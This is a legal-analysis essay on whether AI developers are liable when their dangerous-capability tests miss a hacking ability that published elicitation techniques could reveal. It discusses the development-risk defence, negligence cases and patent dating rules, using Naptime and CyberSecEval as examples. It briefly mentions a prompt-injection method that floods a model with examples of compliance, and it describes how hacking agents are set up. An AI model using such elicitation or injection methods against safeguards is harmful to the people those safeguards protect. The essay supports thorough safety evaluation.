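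Finland has long refused the defence for all products and is keeping that rule. Hungary restricts the defence for medicines and Germany for genetic engineering products. As of June, the Czech, Danish, Dutch and Swedish drafts all retained the defence, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). None of these exclusions is specific to AI, but Finland's is broad enough to include it. A Finnish claimant could therefore win even if no technique anywhere would have revealed the model's ability. Faegre Drinker warns that such differences may lead claimants to seek out the most favourable country in which to sue.

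### Elicitation as a way of discovering a defect

The wording of the defence suits elicitation because it concerns the means of discovering a defect. An elicitation technique reveals what a model can do, roughly as a laboratory test reveals a virus in donated blood. A blood service can't find a virus if nobody has invented a test for it, but it can no longer call the virus undiscoverable once somebody has published a test.

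In the invented hacking case, methods that were public in March would have raised the score from 12 to 47, and a search method from July raised it to 70. If a model that scores 47 is dangerous enough to be defective, the developer can't use the defence, because the public methods could have revealed the problem in March. If only a model that scores 70 is defective, the defence could succeed, at least for the period before July.

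The high cost of testing could excuse a developer in negligence but not under the defence in Article 11(1)(e). In the version of the case where the 47 took $6 million of repeated attempts, the developer had good reason to stop early, so a court might not find it careless. The defence would probably still fail, because making more attempts was a known technique and would have revealed the ability. The developer could argue that nobody really "could" discover something at that price, but the article's wording gives this argument little support.

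### Whether a hidden ability is a defect at all

The development-risk defence matters only if the model was defective, which the injured person has to prove. Under Article 7 of the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A model that can exploit software flaws may be working as its maker intended, and security teams pay for that ability. The ability alone may not make the model defective, any more than a kitchen knife is defective just because it can be used to stab someone.

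However, Article 7 tells judges to consider all the circumstances, and several of those it lists fit AI models well. One is reasonably foreseeable use, which could include misuse that the developer's own safety policy describes. Another is the effect of other products that people can be expected to use with this one. A scaffold is such a product, so a developer could not easily insist that judges consider only the bare model. A third is how the company presents its product, so if a developer advertises that its model can't help with serious attacks, people may be entitled to expect that it can't.

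A claimant might do better to argue that the model was defective because the developer sold it without the refusals, monitoring or identity checks that a capable hacking model needs. The developer left these safeguards out because of the low score. To use the defence, the developer would have to prove that nobody could have discovered the need for them, so the outcome would again depend on which elicitation techniques existed.

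Poor testing does not in itself make a product defective. If two companies sold identical models, one after excellent testing and the other after none, the models would be equally safe or defective. A bad evaluation matters under product liability mainly because it can leave a dangerous model without safeguards, and a published score may affect what people expect of the model.

Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage, here the attacker's, does not reduce the developer's liability. The claimant must still show that the defect was a cause of the damage, which would be difficult if the attacker could easily have used another model.

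### The most advanced knowledge, if it was accessible

The leading judgment on the defence is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997). Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 had reworded the defence so that it depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission objected that this would excuse any producer who took its industry's standard precautions, which would turn strict liability back into negligence.

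The Court dismissed the case because the Commission had not shown that British judges would read the Act that way. BIICL's *Commission v UK*, a case note from a British legal research institute, comments that the Commission would have been wiser to wait until a British court had applied the Act.

But the judges did explain that the defence refers to the most advanced knowledge that exists in any industry, regardless of the practices and safety standards in the producer's own. The producer's actual knowledge makes no difference, because the law presumes that the producer was informed. The only limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation.

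In the hacking case, the better method would count as available knowledge because somebody had published it, even if the publisher was a university security group that had never trained a model. Showing that every AI company had tested without a command line in March would not help the developer.

The Court left the meaning of "accessible" largely to national judges. Its adviser in the case, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, had gone into more detail in a passage reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*. In his view, a single opinion that a product might be dangerous makes the risk foreseeable, even if every other scientist disagrees, as long as the opinion had a realistic chance of reaching the producer. He contrasted an American study in an international English-language journal with similar research by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a local journal that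 never left the region. He thought it would be unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know about the second.

The Manchuria example no longer suits AI. China is a leading centre of AI research, much of its work appears online, and translation software has made language a weak excuse for missing it. An English judge raised a related doubt in 2001, noting that Manchuria would be a poor example if the region were renowned for the product in question. He suggested that the exception better describes unpublished research kept in a company's own laboratory.

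On that reading, a developer would not be held to an elicitation method that a rival kept secret. The case is harder when the developer itself kept the method secret. Taken literally, the Court's test makes the individual producer's knowledge irrelevant, so even the developer's own secret method might not count against it. I doubt any court would accept this argument from a company that had already found the defect with its own method, and the company could still face a negligence claim.

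### When the general risk was already known

Mr Justice Burton raised the doubts about Manchuria in *A v National Blood Authority*, a 2001 High Court decision in London. The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products after 1 March 1988. About one bag of blood in a hundred was infected. Doctors knew of the risk, but for part of that time they had no specific test to identify infected bags. Japan introduced one in late 1989, and British screening began in September 1991.

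The blood authorities argued that the defence should protect them if they could not have found the infection in the particular bag. Burton rejected this and held that the defence covers a defect only until accessible information shows that it exists. After that, a producer who keeps supplying the product does so at its own risk, even if it can't tell which items are affected.

People in the field know that models can have abilities that the first tests miss, and many developers say so in their own safety reports. If that counts as a known risk in Burton's sense, no AI developer could use the defence.

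The comparison with blood is weaker than it looks, though. The blood services knew what the defect was and roughly how often it occurred, and lacked only a way of finding the infected bags. Every copy of a model is the same, and the developer doesn't know whether the model has the dangerous ability at all. Knowing that models sometimes have hidden abilities is more like knowing that new drugs sometimes have unexpected side effects. If such general knowledge defeated the defence, the defence would protect almost nobody, yet Burton accepted that it protects producers against unknown risks.

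Burton's reasoning applies much more strongly when a developer has more specific knowledge. Suppose published work shows that a debugger and repeated attempts enable several models of similar size to write exploits competently, and a developer then releases a comparable model after testing it with a bare prompt. The developer doesn't know that its own model has the ability, but it knows of a particular danger that is likely to be present. The Naptime results were evidence of this type from June 2024, though only for small practice programs.

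Disclosing the risk could also help a developer. Burton thought that a product might not be defective if the public fully knew of its risk and accepted it. But he thought this would take at least publicity, and probably express warnings. A paragraph in a long technical report is unlikely to be enough, especially if the victim never used the model.

Courts elsewhere have disagreed about known risks that cannot be detected in the individual item. In 1999 an Amsterdam court considered blood from a donor whose HIV infection was too recent for any test to detect. It found the blood defective but let the supplier use the defence. Germany's Federal Supreme Court had refused the defence in 1995 to the maker of a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack, although the factory had carried out seven inspections. Some lawyers read that judgment as denying the defence for every one-off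 manufacturing fault. Burton thought this went too far, because even a one-off fault might be unknown the first time it occurs.

Burton's judgment is not binding in the EU, and English judges have departed from another part of it. He held that whether the producer could have avoided the danger is irrelevant to whether the product is defective. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), which concerned an artificial hip, another High Court judge thought it could sometimes be relevant. There are few decisions on the defence, and a study for the European Commission by the Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research foundation, found in the early 2000s that its use in Europe was still rather limited.

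### A date that moves while the developer keeps control

Under the 1985 directive, the relevant knowledge is what existed when the producer put the product into circulation. For a model, that is the release date, which may be weeks after testing. A technique published in the interim would not make the earlier testing careless, but it could defeat the producer's defence.

The new directive extends the period until the product leaves the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply software updates or upgrades, directly or through someone else. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it at any time, so it keeps control until it shuts the model down.

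Article 11(1)(e) leaves some doubt about what the developer must prove. It refers to the time of sale "or" the period of control, so a developer might argue that it can choose either. The added words about control would then have almost no effect on producers, who could always choose the day of release. The directive's preamble mentions only the period of control, which supports the stricter reading that the defect must have been undiscoverable throughout that period.

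Suppose the developer in the hacking case finishes its test on 1 March 2027 and releases the model in Europe on 1 April. The table shows whether the defence would probably succeed on the stricter reading, assuming that the model is defective and only the new technique could have revealed the defect.

| Technique published | Harm occurs | Hosted model | Released weights, if control ended at release |
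|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | May | Fails | Fails |
| July | May | Probably succeeds | Succeeds |
| July | October | Probably fails | Succeeds |

For the hosted model, the defence is only "probably" available for the May harm in the second row because the period of control continues after the harm. Under a literal reading of the article, a discovery in July could defeat the defence for an injury in May. It would be more sensible for a court to consider only the knowledge available up to the time of the injury.

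The developer is in a weaker position on the October harm. Its March test was as good as anyone's, but by October it had spent months offering a model whose danger a published technique could reveal. The article has no grace period for reading the new paper and repeating the test. A court might allow some time by holding that a technique becomes accessible only once news of it has spread. The EU's Code of Practice separately calls for developers to keep their risk assessments up to date, while the directive only makes them liable for harm if they miss something.

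A developer that releases its model's weights may lose control of the model on the day of release, since it can't change or recall copies on other people's computers. If so, later techniques don't count against it. But the directive refers to the ability to *supply* updates, and the developer can still publish a corrected version, just as makers of ordinary software publish patches that users may ignore. Control also includes modifications that the manufacturer authorises, and an open licence usually permits users to modify the model. A claimant could use either point to argue that control continues.

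A developer that releases weights for free may still fall under the directive, because the exclusion for free and open-source software covers only software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Anyone who substantially modifies the model outside the developer's control and then puts it on the market also counts as a manufacturer.

If courts do treat release as the end of control, they would awkwardly expose a company that can still fix its model to a growing risk of liability, but not a company that has made its model impossible to recall. Britain may have to settle the same point. The Law Commission's review asked whether to change the defence for products that producers update over time, according to Weightmans' *Product Liability Shake Up On The Horizon* (2026). Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026) reports that in October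 the Commission provisionally proposed keeping the defence and adapting it to digital products.

### American courts on expert knowledge and feasibility

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and whether a product is defective often depends on what could have been known about its risks. Under the *Restatement (Third)* of 1998, an influential summary of American law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced its foreseeable risks. A claimant may therefore have to show that the danger was foreseeable before the producer has to present a defense.

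In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court applying Texas law held manufacturers of asbestos insulation to the knowledge and skill of an expert. Clarence Borel had worked with the insulation for over thirty years and developed fatal lung disease. The court required manufacturers to keep up with scientific discoveries and to test their products, with more research where the danger was greater. Under this rule, an AI developer could not plead ignorance of a published technique. It would also be responsible for what proper testing would have shown, even if nobody had published anything about its model.

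New Jersey's Supreme Court went much further in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), another asbestos case, by refusing to let the manufacturers argue that the danger had been undiscoverable. The court reasoned that producers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that liability would encourage them to invest in safety research. It also thought that a trial about what science could have discovered decades earlier would confuse juries. Under this approach, an AI developer would be liable for harm from a model's ability even if only a much later technique could reveal that ability.

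Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the same court confined *Beshada* to its own facts. The case concerned an antibiotic that had discoloured a child's teeth. The court held that a drug company would be liable for failing to warn of a danger if information about it had been "reasonably available or obtainable" when the company sold the drug. The company had to prove that the information was not, since it was in the best position to know. The court added that a manufacturer who learns, or should have learned, of a danger after the sale may have to warn people then. An American developer could therefore face something like Europe's moving date, though only as a duty to take reasonable steps.

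*Feldman* is the closest of these cases to the idea of a reasonably available technique. "Obtainable" is slightly broader than "known". If a day's work with ordinary tools would have revealed a model's ability, the information was arguably obtainable even if no paper had described that exact set-up.

The Texas Supreme Court considered feasibility in *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980). A fishing boat hit a stump and threw Samuel Bailey into the water, then circled back with its motor running and killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a kill switch, which stops the motor when the driver falls out. The seller replied that such switches had not been available when it sold the boat. The court held that evidence of this was admissible and restored the jury's verdict for the seller. It distinguished industry custom from feasibility, which it said depended on scientific knowledge,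 economic feasibility and practical difficulty.

This gives a developer more room than the European defence does, because cost and practicality count. Following a poor custom is still no excuse, as in the 1932 tugboat case, *The T.J. Hooper*. But it can be hard to tell a poor custom from a practical limit. Dissenting judges in *Boatland* thought the switch was so simple that the industry could have fitted it much earlier. A claimant could argue the same about a loop that returns error messages to a model. If any competent programmer could have written one in an afternoon, the lack of a ready-made version is little evidence that it was unavailable.

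### Who has to prove what

In a negligence claim, the injured person normally has to prove that the developer should have used the technique. Under both European directives, the injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but the developer has to prove the development-risk defence by showing that no accessible method would have revealed the defect.

A date-restricted re-run would be the natural evidence. If independent testers try every promising technique from the period and the model still solves only 12 exercises, the developer has a strong case. A re-run with only one technique is much weaker evidence, because another might have worked. If the model solves 47 exercises in a re-run with methods that were public at the time, and that is enough to make it defective, the defence probably fails however little the developer knew.

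Under Article 9 of the new directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. In an elicitation dispute, this could include transcripts, trial runs with other scaffolds, testing budgets, and messages about techniques that the team considered and dropped. An internal run in February that scored 47 would be very damaging to the developer, because it would show that someone had discovered the ability. Reed Smith warns that in many EU countries even a company's communications with its in-house lawyers are not protected.

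The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. Germany has gone further on both disclosure and protection. As A&O Shearman explain, German courts can order third parties such as suppliers and software providers to disclose evidence, which could include a contractor who ran the developer's tests. The courts can also appoint an independent expert to examine sensitive material, such as source code or training data, before the other side sees it.

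If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. In Germany, this presumption does not apply when a third party refuses to disclose evidence. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a developer that deleted its transcripts years ago may have little to hand over. Claimants can generally sue up to ten years after a product goes on the market, or up to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, but most AI models disappear from public use far sooner.

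The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. It is an open question whether the AI Act's testing duties for the most powerful models count as such a requirement. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their drafts, which would make this presumption easier for claimants to use.

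The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. None of them concerns the state of knowledge, and none needs to, because the developer already bears the burden of proof on it. The presumptions help with the claimant's hardest task, showing that a model with an undetected ability was defective.

Britain may adopt a blunter rule for cases where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. Under a Law Commission proposal described by Mondaq, the defendant would either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or take on the burden of disproving it. Responses are due by 14 January 2027, according to the Law Commission's *Product liability* page.

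## When a technique became known

Even when a re-run has tied the gain to a technique, someone still has to establish when people in the field learned of it. A technique can have several dates, because its inventors may post a preprint, revise it, release their code, write a blog post and give a talk in different months.

### What each date proves

In the invented hacking case, the developer finished its test on 1 March. Suppose the error-message loop was new that year. Researchers described it on 10 January in a preprint, a paper released before peer review, but had tested it only on ordinary programming. On 20 April they posted a third version of the preprint that added results on hacking.

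A preprint posted in January may describe a technique, with evidence that it helps with hacking added only in April. The first version proves that the idea was public in January, but a developer that tested its model in March could not have seen the hacking results, because they did not exist yet. Somebody who opens the paper in September may see those results under the January date and wrongly conclude that the developer ignored them. Preprint servers normally keep old versions, so an investigator can read the one that was current on the testing date.

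Citations can also make a technique look newer than it is. ReAct, a method of prompting a model to alternate between reasoning and taking actions, first appeared in October 2022, but some later papers cite it as a 2023 paper.

Released code is stronger evidence than a paper that a technique was available, because outsiders can run it. But its dates are easy to misread. A team may work in private for a year and then publish the whole project with the original date still attached to every change, even though outsiders couldn't use any of it until it was published. The useful feature may also have been added in an update months after the first release.

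Blog posts often come out before papers, and busy engineers are more likely to read them, but an author can rewrite one without leaving a trace. A talk shows that the people in the room heard about the technique, but everyone else may have had to wait for the slides or the recording.

The first use of a technique in a published dangerous-capability evaluation is the best evidence that it works for that purpose, but it is often the latest of the possible dates for when the technique became known. Using this date would be a mistake, because developers could postpone it for as long as they liked by not adopting the technique.

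Authors' claims to be first are weak evidence of when a technique became known, too. In February 2024, Shao, Chen and colleagues wrote in *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* that nobody had yet evaluated how well language models solve capture-the-flag challenges with a fully automated workflow. In these challenges, players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. But InterCode, a 2023 framework in which models run code and see the results, already included four easy challenges of this type, and a published log shows GPT-4 working through one and submitting a flag. The claim is defensible because four hand-picked puzzles are hardly an evaluation, but relying on it would date the idea too late.

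### Dating the parts of Project Naptime

Glazunov and Brand list the principles behind Naptime and cite earlier work for several of them, which makes the techniques in their agent unusually easy to date. For written reasoning, they cite Nye and colleagues (2021), who had models write out intermediate steps, and Wei and colleagues (2022), who prompted models with worked examples of such steps. For interactive execution, they cite a 2023 paper by Yang and colleagues, apparently InterCode. For specialised tools, they cite a 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues and another by Shao and colleagues.

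Glazunov and Brand cite nothing for repeated sampling with automatic checking, but it was already an established way of testing models that write code. In 2021, OpenAI researchers scored a model by pass@k, using automatic tests to check each program. ReAct and planning prompts are not on Glazunov and Brand's list, but they closely resemble what Naptime does, and the InterCode experiments used both.

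The table shows the gap between each part's cited date and 18 April 2024, the date printed on the CyberSecEval 2 paper. Most of the citations give only a year, so each gap is counted from the last day of that year, or of the month where the month is clear. The true gaps may be longer.

| Technique | Public source | Before CyberSecEval 2? | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Nye and colleagues, 2021 | Yes | 2 years 3 months |
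| Repeated sampling with automatic checking | OpenAI's tests of code-writing models, 2021 | Yes | 2 years 3 months |
| Reasoning alternating with actions | ReAct, October 2022 | Yes | 1 year 5 months |
| Written reasoning from worked examples | Wei and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | 1 year 3 months |
| Planning prompts | Plan-and-solve prompting, 2023 | Yes | 3 months |
| Interactive execution | InterCode, 2023 | Yes | 3 months |
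| Specialised tools | Shao and colleagues, February 2024 | Yes, if this is the paper cited | 7 weeks |
| Specialised tools | Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Unclear | – |
| The whole agent | Glazunov and Brand, June 2024 | No | – |

The citation to Shao could refer to either the February paper or *NYU CTF Bench* (2024), a collection of capture-the-flag challenges released in June. The February paper came out at least seven weeks before CyberSecEval 2, while *NYU CTF Bench* came out after it. An investigator would need to follow the link in the original post rather than rely on the name and year.

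Even seven weeks may overstate the time available, because Bhatt and colleagues must have finished testing some time before they published. A few weeks make no difference for a technique from 2021, but they could easily make one from a February paper too recent to count as reasonably available.

Deciding how broadly to describe the technique is harder. Giving a model tools was an old idea by April 2024, but giving it a debugger that can stop the program and inspect its memory may have been new, at least for this kind of test. A claimant will prefer the broad description and a developer the narrow one. The fairest choice is probably the broadest description that a competent engineer could have turned into the technique without further research. An engineer who had read about InterCode would very likely have thought of returning a program's errors to the model. It is less obvious that they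 would have designed Naptime's debugger interface, and Glazunov and Brand warn that an interface with too much in it can overwhelm a model. The dates when the parts became known also don't show whether combining them was itself an advance.

Sometimes an evaluation shows what its authors knew. Bhatt and colleagues explained that recent models such as GPT-4 came with Python interpreters, and they wrote a separate set of tests for whether users could abuse one. They also described LLM4Vuln, a framework that improved models' ability to find vulnerabilities by supplying outside knowledge. They chose to stay neutral about the system under test, which is reasonable for a benchmark that others will apply to many systems. Their paper is therefore good evidence that they knew of tools, but it doesn't suggest that leaving them out was careless.

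### What patent law counts as public

Disputes over publication dates arose in patent law long before they arose in AI development. An inventor can't patent something that the public already has, so American courts have had to decide when a document counts as public.

The leading case on temporary displays is *In Re Carol F. Klopfenstein and John L. Brent, Jr* (2004), decided by the Federal Circuit, the American appeals court that hears patent cases. In October 1998, Klopfenstein and Brent showed a 14-slide poster at a meeting of cereal chemists. It explained that putting soy fibre through an extruder twice made it better at lowering cholesterol. The poster stayed up for two and a half days at the meeting, and then for less than a day at Kansas State University. Nobody handed out copies, and no library indexed it. When they applied for a patent two years later, the patent office refused because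 of the poster.

The court agreed with the office. It held that the test is whether the work was publicly accessible, and that copies and indexing are only two signs of this. For a temporary display it weighed four factors:

- how long the display was up
- how expert the audience was
- whether the presenters could reasonably expect that nobody would copy it
- how easy it was to copy

All four factors counted against the inventors. Cereal chemists had three days to take notes from a few short bullet points, and there was no sign against doing so.

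A talk given without slides or copies would not have been a "printed publication" under the rule in that case, and slides shown briefly may not be one either. The current statute also covers anything otherwise available to the public, and the USPTO's *“Printed Publications” as Prior Art* (2024), part of the American patent examiners' manual, notes that a conference talk may now qualify under that wider category.

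Under the manual, an online document counts from the day it was posted, and a capture in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine is accepted as proof of that date unless the applicant can rebut it. Printed dates can be wrong. In one case, a magazine advertising an archery sight was mailed ten days after the inventor applied for the patent, too late to count against the application.

A document can count as accessible without proof that anyone read it, but people must be able to find it. In *Acceleration Bay* (2018), the Federal Circuit considered a technical report on a university website that listed reports only by author or year and had an unreliable search form. The court agreed that the report did not count because a skilled person using reasonable diligence would not have found it. An elicitation technique buried in a long forum thread might not count for the same reason, but a preprint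 with a descriptive title almost certainly would.

Patent law is only an analogy here. Its test is whether the public already had an invention, and a single poster that everyone ignored can be enough, whereas the test for negligence is whether a careful developer would have found the technique and acted on it. A document can hardly count against a developer unless a diligent expert could have located it, and even then it does not prove negligence by itself. The European idea of accessible knowledge, with its example of the Manchurian researcher, is closer to the question of fault, but patent law has more detailed rules about dates.

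A company's confidential report on a technique is not a publication in patent law, however many employees have a copy, but it may be the most damaging document in a negligence case because it shows that the company knew about the technique.

### The developer's own secrets and a rival's

English judges have held since at least 1968 that an employer who knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than average precautions. By the same reasoning, a developer that has found a strong but unpublished elicitation method should not test its model with a weak one just because the rest of the industry does. A technique that a rival has kept secret doesn't count when judging whether the developer was negligent.

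Glazunov and Brand had been working on Naptime since the middle of 2023, but Google did not publish the framework until June 2024. In April 2024, Google therefore knew about it while Meta did not. Any criticism of Meta's tests has to rest on the parts of Naptime that were already public by then.

The Project Zero team had hoped that a model could explore several hypotheses in a single run, but found this very inefficient and switched to many separate runs. Failures like this often go unpublished, though knowing about them can save another team months of work.

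If a government institute shows a developer a technique in confidence, the developer knows about it from that day, even though the public doesn't.

### When one team's knowledge counts as the company's

Suppose that in January 2024 a Google team other than Project Zero had tested one of the company's models for hacking ability with a bare prompt. Many AI companies are large enough for something like this to happen. Should Project Zero's private work count against that test?

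Courts often treat a company as knowing what its employees learn if that knowledge is relevant to their jobs. Applied strictly, this would favour Google, because Project Zero's job is to find flaws in software, not to test Google's models. But for the people running a hacking test, the vulnerability researchers in their own company were among the best advisers they could have found, and asking them would have taken very little effort. A sensible rule would count a team's knowledge as the company's if its members took part in the evaluation or if a careful tester would have consulted them.

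That rule makes the details of the private work important. "Since mid-2023" dates the start of the project, but not when the agent began to work well. A half-built tool in the autumn of 2023 would be weak evidence against a test in January, while a run in December that had solved most of the exercises would be strong evidence. Only internal records such as dated results, code changes and messages between teams could show which it was. Glazunov and Brand's post ends by mentioning their colleagues at Google DeepMind, which develops the company's Gemini models, so the two groups were in contact by June 2024, and it would matter a great deal when that contact began.

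Companies have good reasons to restrict some of what employees share with each other. For example, vulnerability researchers often can't tell colleagues about a flaw until the software's maker has fixed it. But the need to keep a flaw secret would rarely justify withholding the general method of giving a model a debugger and several attempts.

### Whether this rewards ignorance

If private knowledge of a technique counts against developers, their easiest way to limit liability might be to hire no elicitation researchers, or to keep them well away from the people who run the safety tests.

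The UK Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Baker (Respondent) v Quantum Clothing Group Limited (Appellants) and others* (2011), which concerned hearing loss in English knitting factories. An official code of 1972 recommended a noise limit of 90 decibels, but some workers could lose hearing at 85 to 90. By a majority of three to two, the court held that an average employer could rely on the code until 1988, when a consultation document made a stricter European proposal widely known. Two companies had understood the danger by the start of 1983. The court allowed employers two years to act once they knew of the danger, so these two companies were potentially liable from 1985 and average employers only from 1990.

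A developer that did not know about a technique can usually still be held to constructive knowledge, meaning what it should have known. In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers (North Shields) Ltd*, a 1984 case about deafness among shipyard workers, Mr Justice Mustill accepted that an employer can be negligent for showing no initiative in seeking out facts that are not obvious. A developer that never reads the literature would therefore be in the same position as one that had read it properly. But he also said courts should be slow to blame an employer for not "ploughing a lone furrow", that is, for not going further than the rest of its industry. Industry practice influences the standard without deciding it, so developers may still get some protection if the whole industry reads too little.

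This reply works for published techniques, but not for those a developer would have discovered only by doing its own research. A company that does no such research will never have damaging findings of its own. The manufacturer's duty to test in *Borel*, the American asbestos case, would close part of that gap.

The objection also overstates the legal risk of learning about better techniques. The two knitting companies were exposed to liability because they knew of the danger and did too little about it. Likewise, a developer risks liability if it discovers a better technique and leaves it out of its next test, but using the technique makes the score more accurate and adds no legal risk.

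Some disincentive remains. A research group may have a hundred half-tested ideas, and a claimant can wait to see which one worked and then produce an old message that mentions it. Judges could limit this by asking what the group had good reason to believe about the idea at the time. One enthusiastic message is much weaker evidence of that than a set of trial runs that showed a large gain.

### How long a developer has to catch up

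After a technique is published, a developer needs time to notice the paper, decide that it is worth trying, get it working and repeat the tests. The law has allowed very different amounts of time for this.

In 1953, the English Court of Appeal heard the case of a patient left paralysed after an operation. Six months before the operation, *The Lancet* had published a report that the procedure could cause paralysis, but the doctor had not read it. The court rejected the claim because doctors can't read every article in the medical press. It would have taken a different view of a doctor who ignored a series of warnings.

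In *Baker*, the Court of Appeal would have given employers six to nine months to act on the new knowledge, but the UK Supreme Court restored the trial judge's two years. Both periods started when the risk became generally known, not at the first hint of it. *Case Comment* (Woods, 2011) explains that the Supreme Court thought the lower court had relied too much on an early draft proposal for the European directive. The two dissenting judges would have started the period in the 1970s, since material available by 1976 showed that lower noise levels could damage hearing and ear protection was affordable.

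In the Naptime case, the length of the grace period makes a big difference. Based on the minimum gaps in the table, if the grace period before April 2024 were two years, written reasoning and repeated sampling would be the only techniques a tester should already have been using. A nine-month period would add ReAct and prompting with worked examples. A three-month period would add planning prompts and interactive execution, and the list would then include most of what an agent needs.

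Two years is surely too long for AI. The employers in *Baker* had to protect workers in noisy factories, whereas a tester may only need to change a prompt or install a program, and many models don't stay on sale for two years. An April 2024 paper by Bhatt and colleagues includes a prompt-injection method that floods the model with examples of compliance. It cites a demonstration of the method from the same year, so at most fifteen weeks separated the two. The team may have been using the method before the demonstration and added the citation later, and a new prompt is far less work than a new agent. Still, the example suggests that a few months can be enough for a team to adopt a simple technique in its own field.

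A short period would be unfair for a claim that nobody has confirmed. Researchers post thousands of AI preprints, and many of the gains they report disappear on other tasks. The InterCode experiments compared ReAct with a simpler method that let GPT-3.5 Turbo keep trying. ReAct raised the model's success rate on database queries from 47.3% to 58.7%, but cut it on command-line tasks from 46.5% to 20.5%. A developer that had read only the first result would have had good reason to use ReAct in a hacking test, and might have got a lower score as a result.

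It therefore makes more sense to start the grace period when a second team confirms the technique, or when a widely used tool adopts it, than on the day of the first preprint. Its length should depend on how long a competent team would need to try the technique. A technique that already runs in the developer's own products needs no grace period. For an agent that takes months to build, half a year might be reasonable. The slow pace of academic evaluations is a poor guide, because academics seldom have a developer's staff or budget. A single unconfirmed preprint could still matter if the possible harm were severe and a quick trial would require almost no resources.

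Developers should be able to show how they kept up with new techniques. A monthly list, with a line on why the team tried or rejected each technique, would be good evidence that the team missed something in good faith. It would also record when the team first heard of each technique. That date could be used against the developer, which gives a cautious lawyer another reason to advise against keeping the list.

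Researchers sometimes withhold a method because attackers could use it. They might announce that a little fine-tuning sharply raised a model's score on a virology test, without releasing the training data or procedure. Other developers would then know that a large gain was possible, but not how to get it. The Federal Circuit noted a similar point in *Klopfenstein*, citing an earlier decision about lecture slides shown too briefly for a skilled person to make or use the invention. On that reasoning, the announcement doesn't make the method known. But developers would learn from it that their own low virology scores may understate what their models can do, and they could ask the researchers for the details in confidence. A developer that asked and was refused has a much better excuse than one that never asked.

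## Whether a known technique could have been used

A developer may know about a technique and still be unable to use it. The developer needs working code or the ability to write it, enough computing power, staff who can set the technique up, time to run it, and suitable access to the model. It also needs some evidence that the technique will work on its own model and task. A company that can train a leading model will usually meet the practical requirements easily, so most serious disputes will probably be about whether the technique could have been expected to work. A small firm that has fine-tuned somebody else's model may struggle with all of these requirements.

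Lack of time is a weak excuse for a developer that chooses its own release date, though it is a fairer one for an outside tester with two weeks' access to the model.

### Why developers have more access than outsiders

Outsiders usually use a commercial model through a paid interface that returns only text. The developer has the model's weights, so it can fine-tune the model, remove its refusals, and control which tokens (word fragments) the model can output next.

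The last of these powers matters for hacking agents, which can fail because the model writes a command in the wrong format. One fix is to block every token that would break the format. OpenAI began selling this as a feature called structured output on 6 August 2024, according to its *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024). Willison, writing about the launch, pointed out that free tools such as jsonformer could already guarantee the format for models with open weights, because they act directly on the choice of the next token. OpenAI credits jsonformer and several similar projects as inspiration.

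In March 2024, someone testing GPT-4 from outside OpenAI could ask for a format and retry when the model got it wrong, but could not force the model to follow it. OpenAI could have forced GPT-4 to follow a format, and Google could have done the same with Gemini. A feature's launch date therefore shows when customers could use it, but the developer may have been able to use the same method much earlier.

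### What a developer's own products show

A developer that uses a technique to sell its model can hardly argue that it could not have used the same technique to test the model for danger. In December 2023, Google's technical report *Gemini* advertised a score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. To get that score, Google had the model reason through each question 32 times and took the most common answer if enough of the attempts agreed. With a plainer method, the model scored 83.7%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so this took roughly 450,000 written answers. Ten attempts at each of 81 hacking tasks would be only 810 runs, though each would be much longer.

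The same report describes AlphaCode 2, a system for programming contests. Google fine-tuned Gemini Pro on contest problems, had it write a huge number of candidate programs, and used a second fine-tuned copy to pick the best. Google therefore had the staff, code and computing power to fine-tune Gemini and sample from it at scale at least three months before it published its hacking tests in March 2024.

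This is strong evidence that the techniques were usable, but much weaker evidence that they would have helped. Sampling 32 times raised Gemini Ultra's MMLU score by 6 points and GPT-4's by less than 1. Hacking exercises also differ from exams, but in a way that favours repeated attempts, because a capture-the-flag challenge confirms the correct flag as soon as the model submits it. In an exam, the model has to guess which of its 32 answers is right.

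Earlier safety tests by the same company are even better evidence that it could have used a technique. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compares how testers set up their hacking evaluations. OpenAI reported results for 12 attempts per task when it released o3, and Anthropic reported results for 30 when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If either company later tested a similar model with only one attempt per task, it would need a good explanation.

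### From 24 of 81 to 81 of 85

InterCode-CTF contains 100 capture-the-flag challenges from picoCTF, a competition for high school students. In March 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of the 81 challenges they used. In December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported that agents using OpenAI's models had solved 81 of 85. The paper came from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities.

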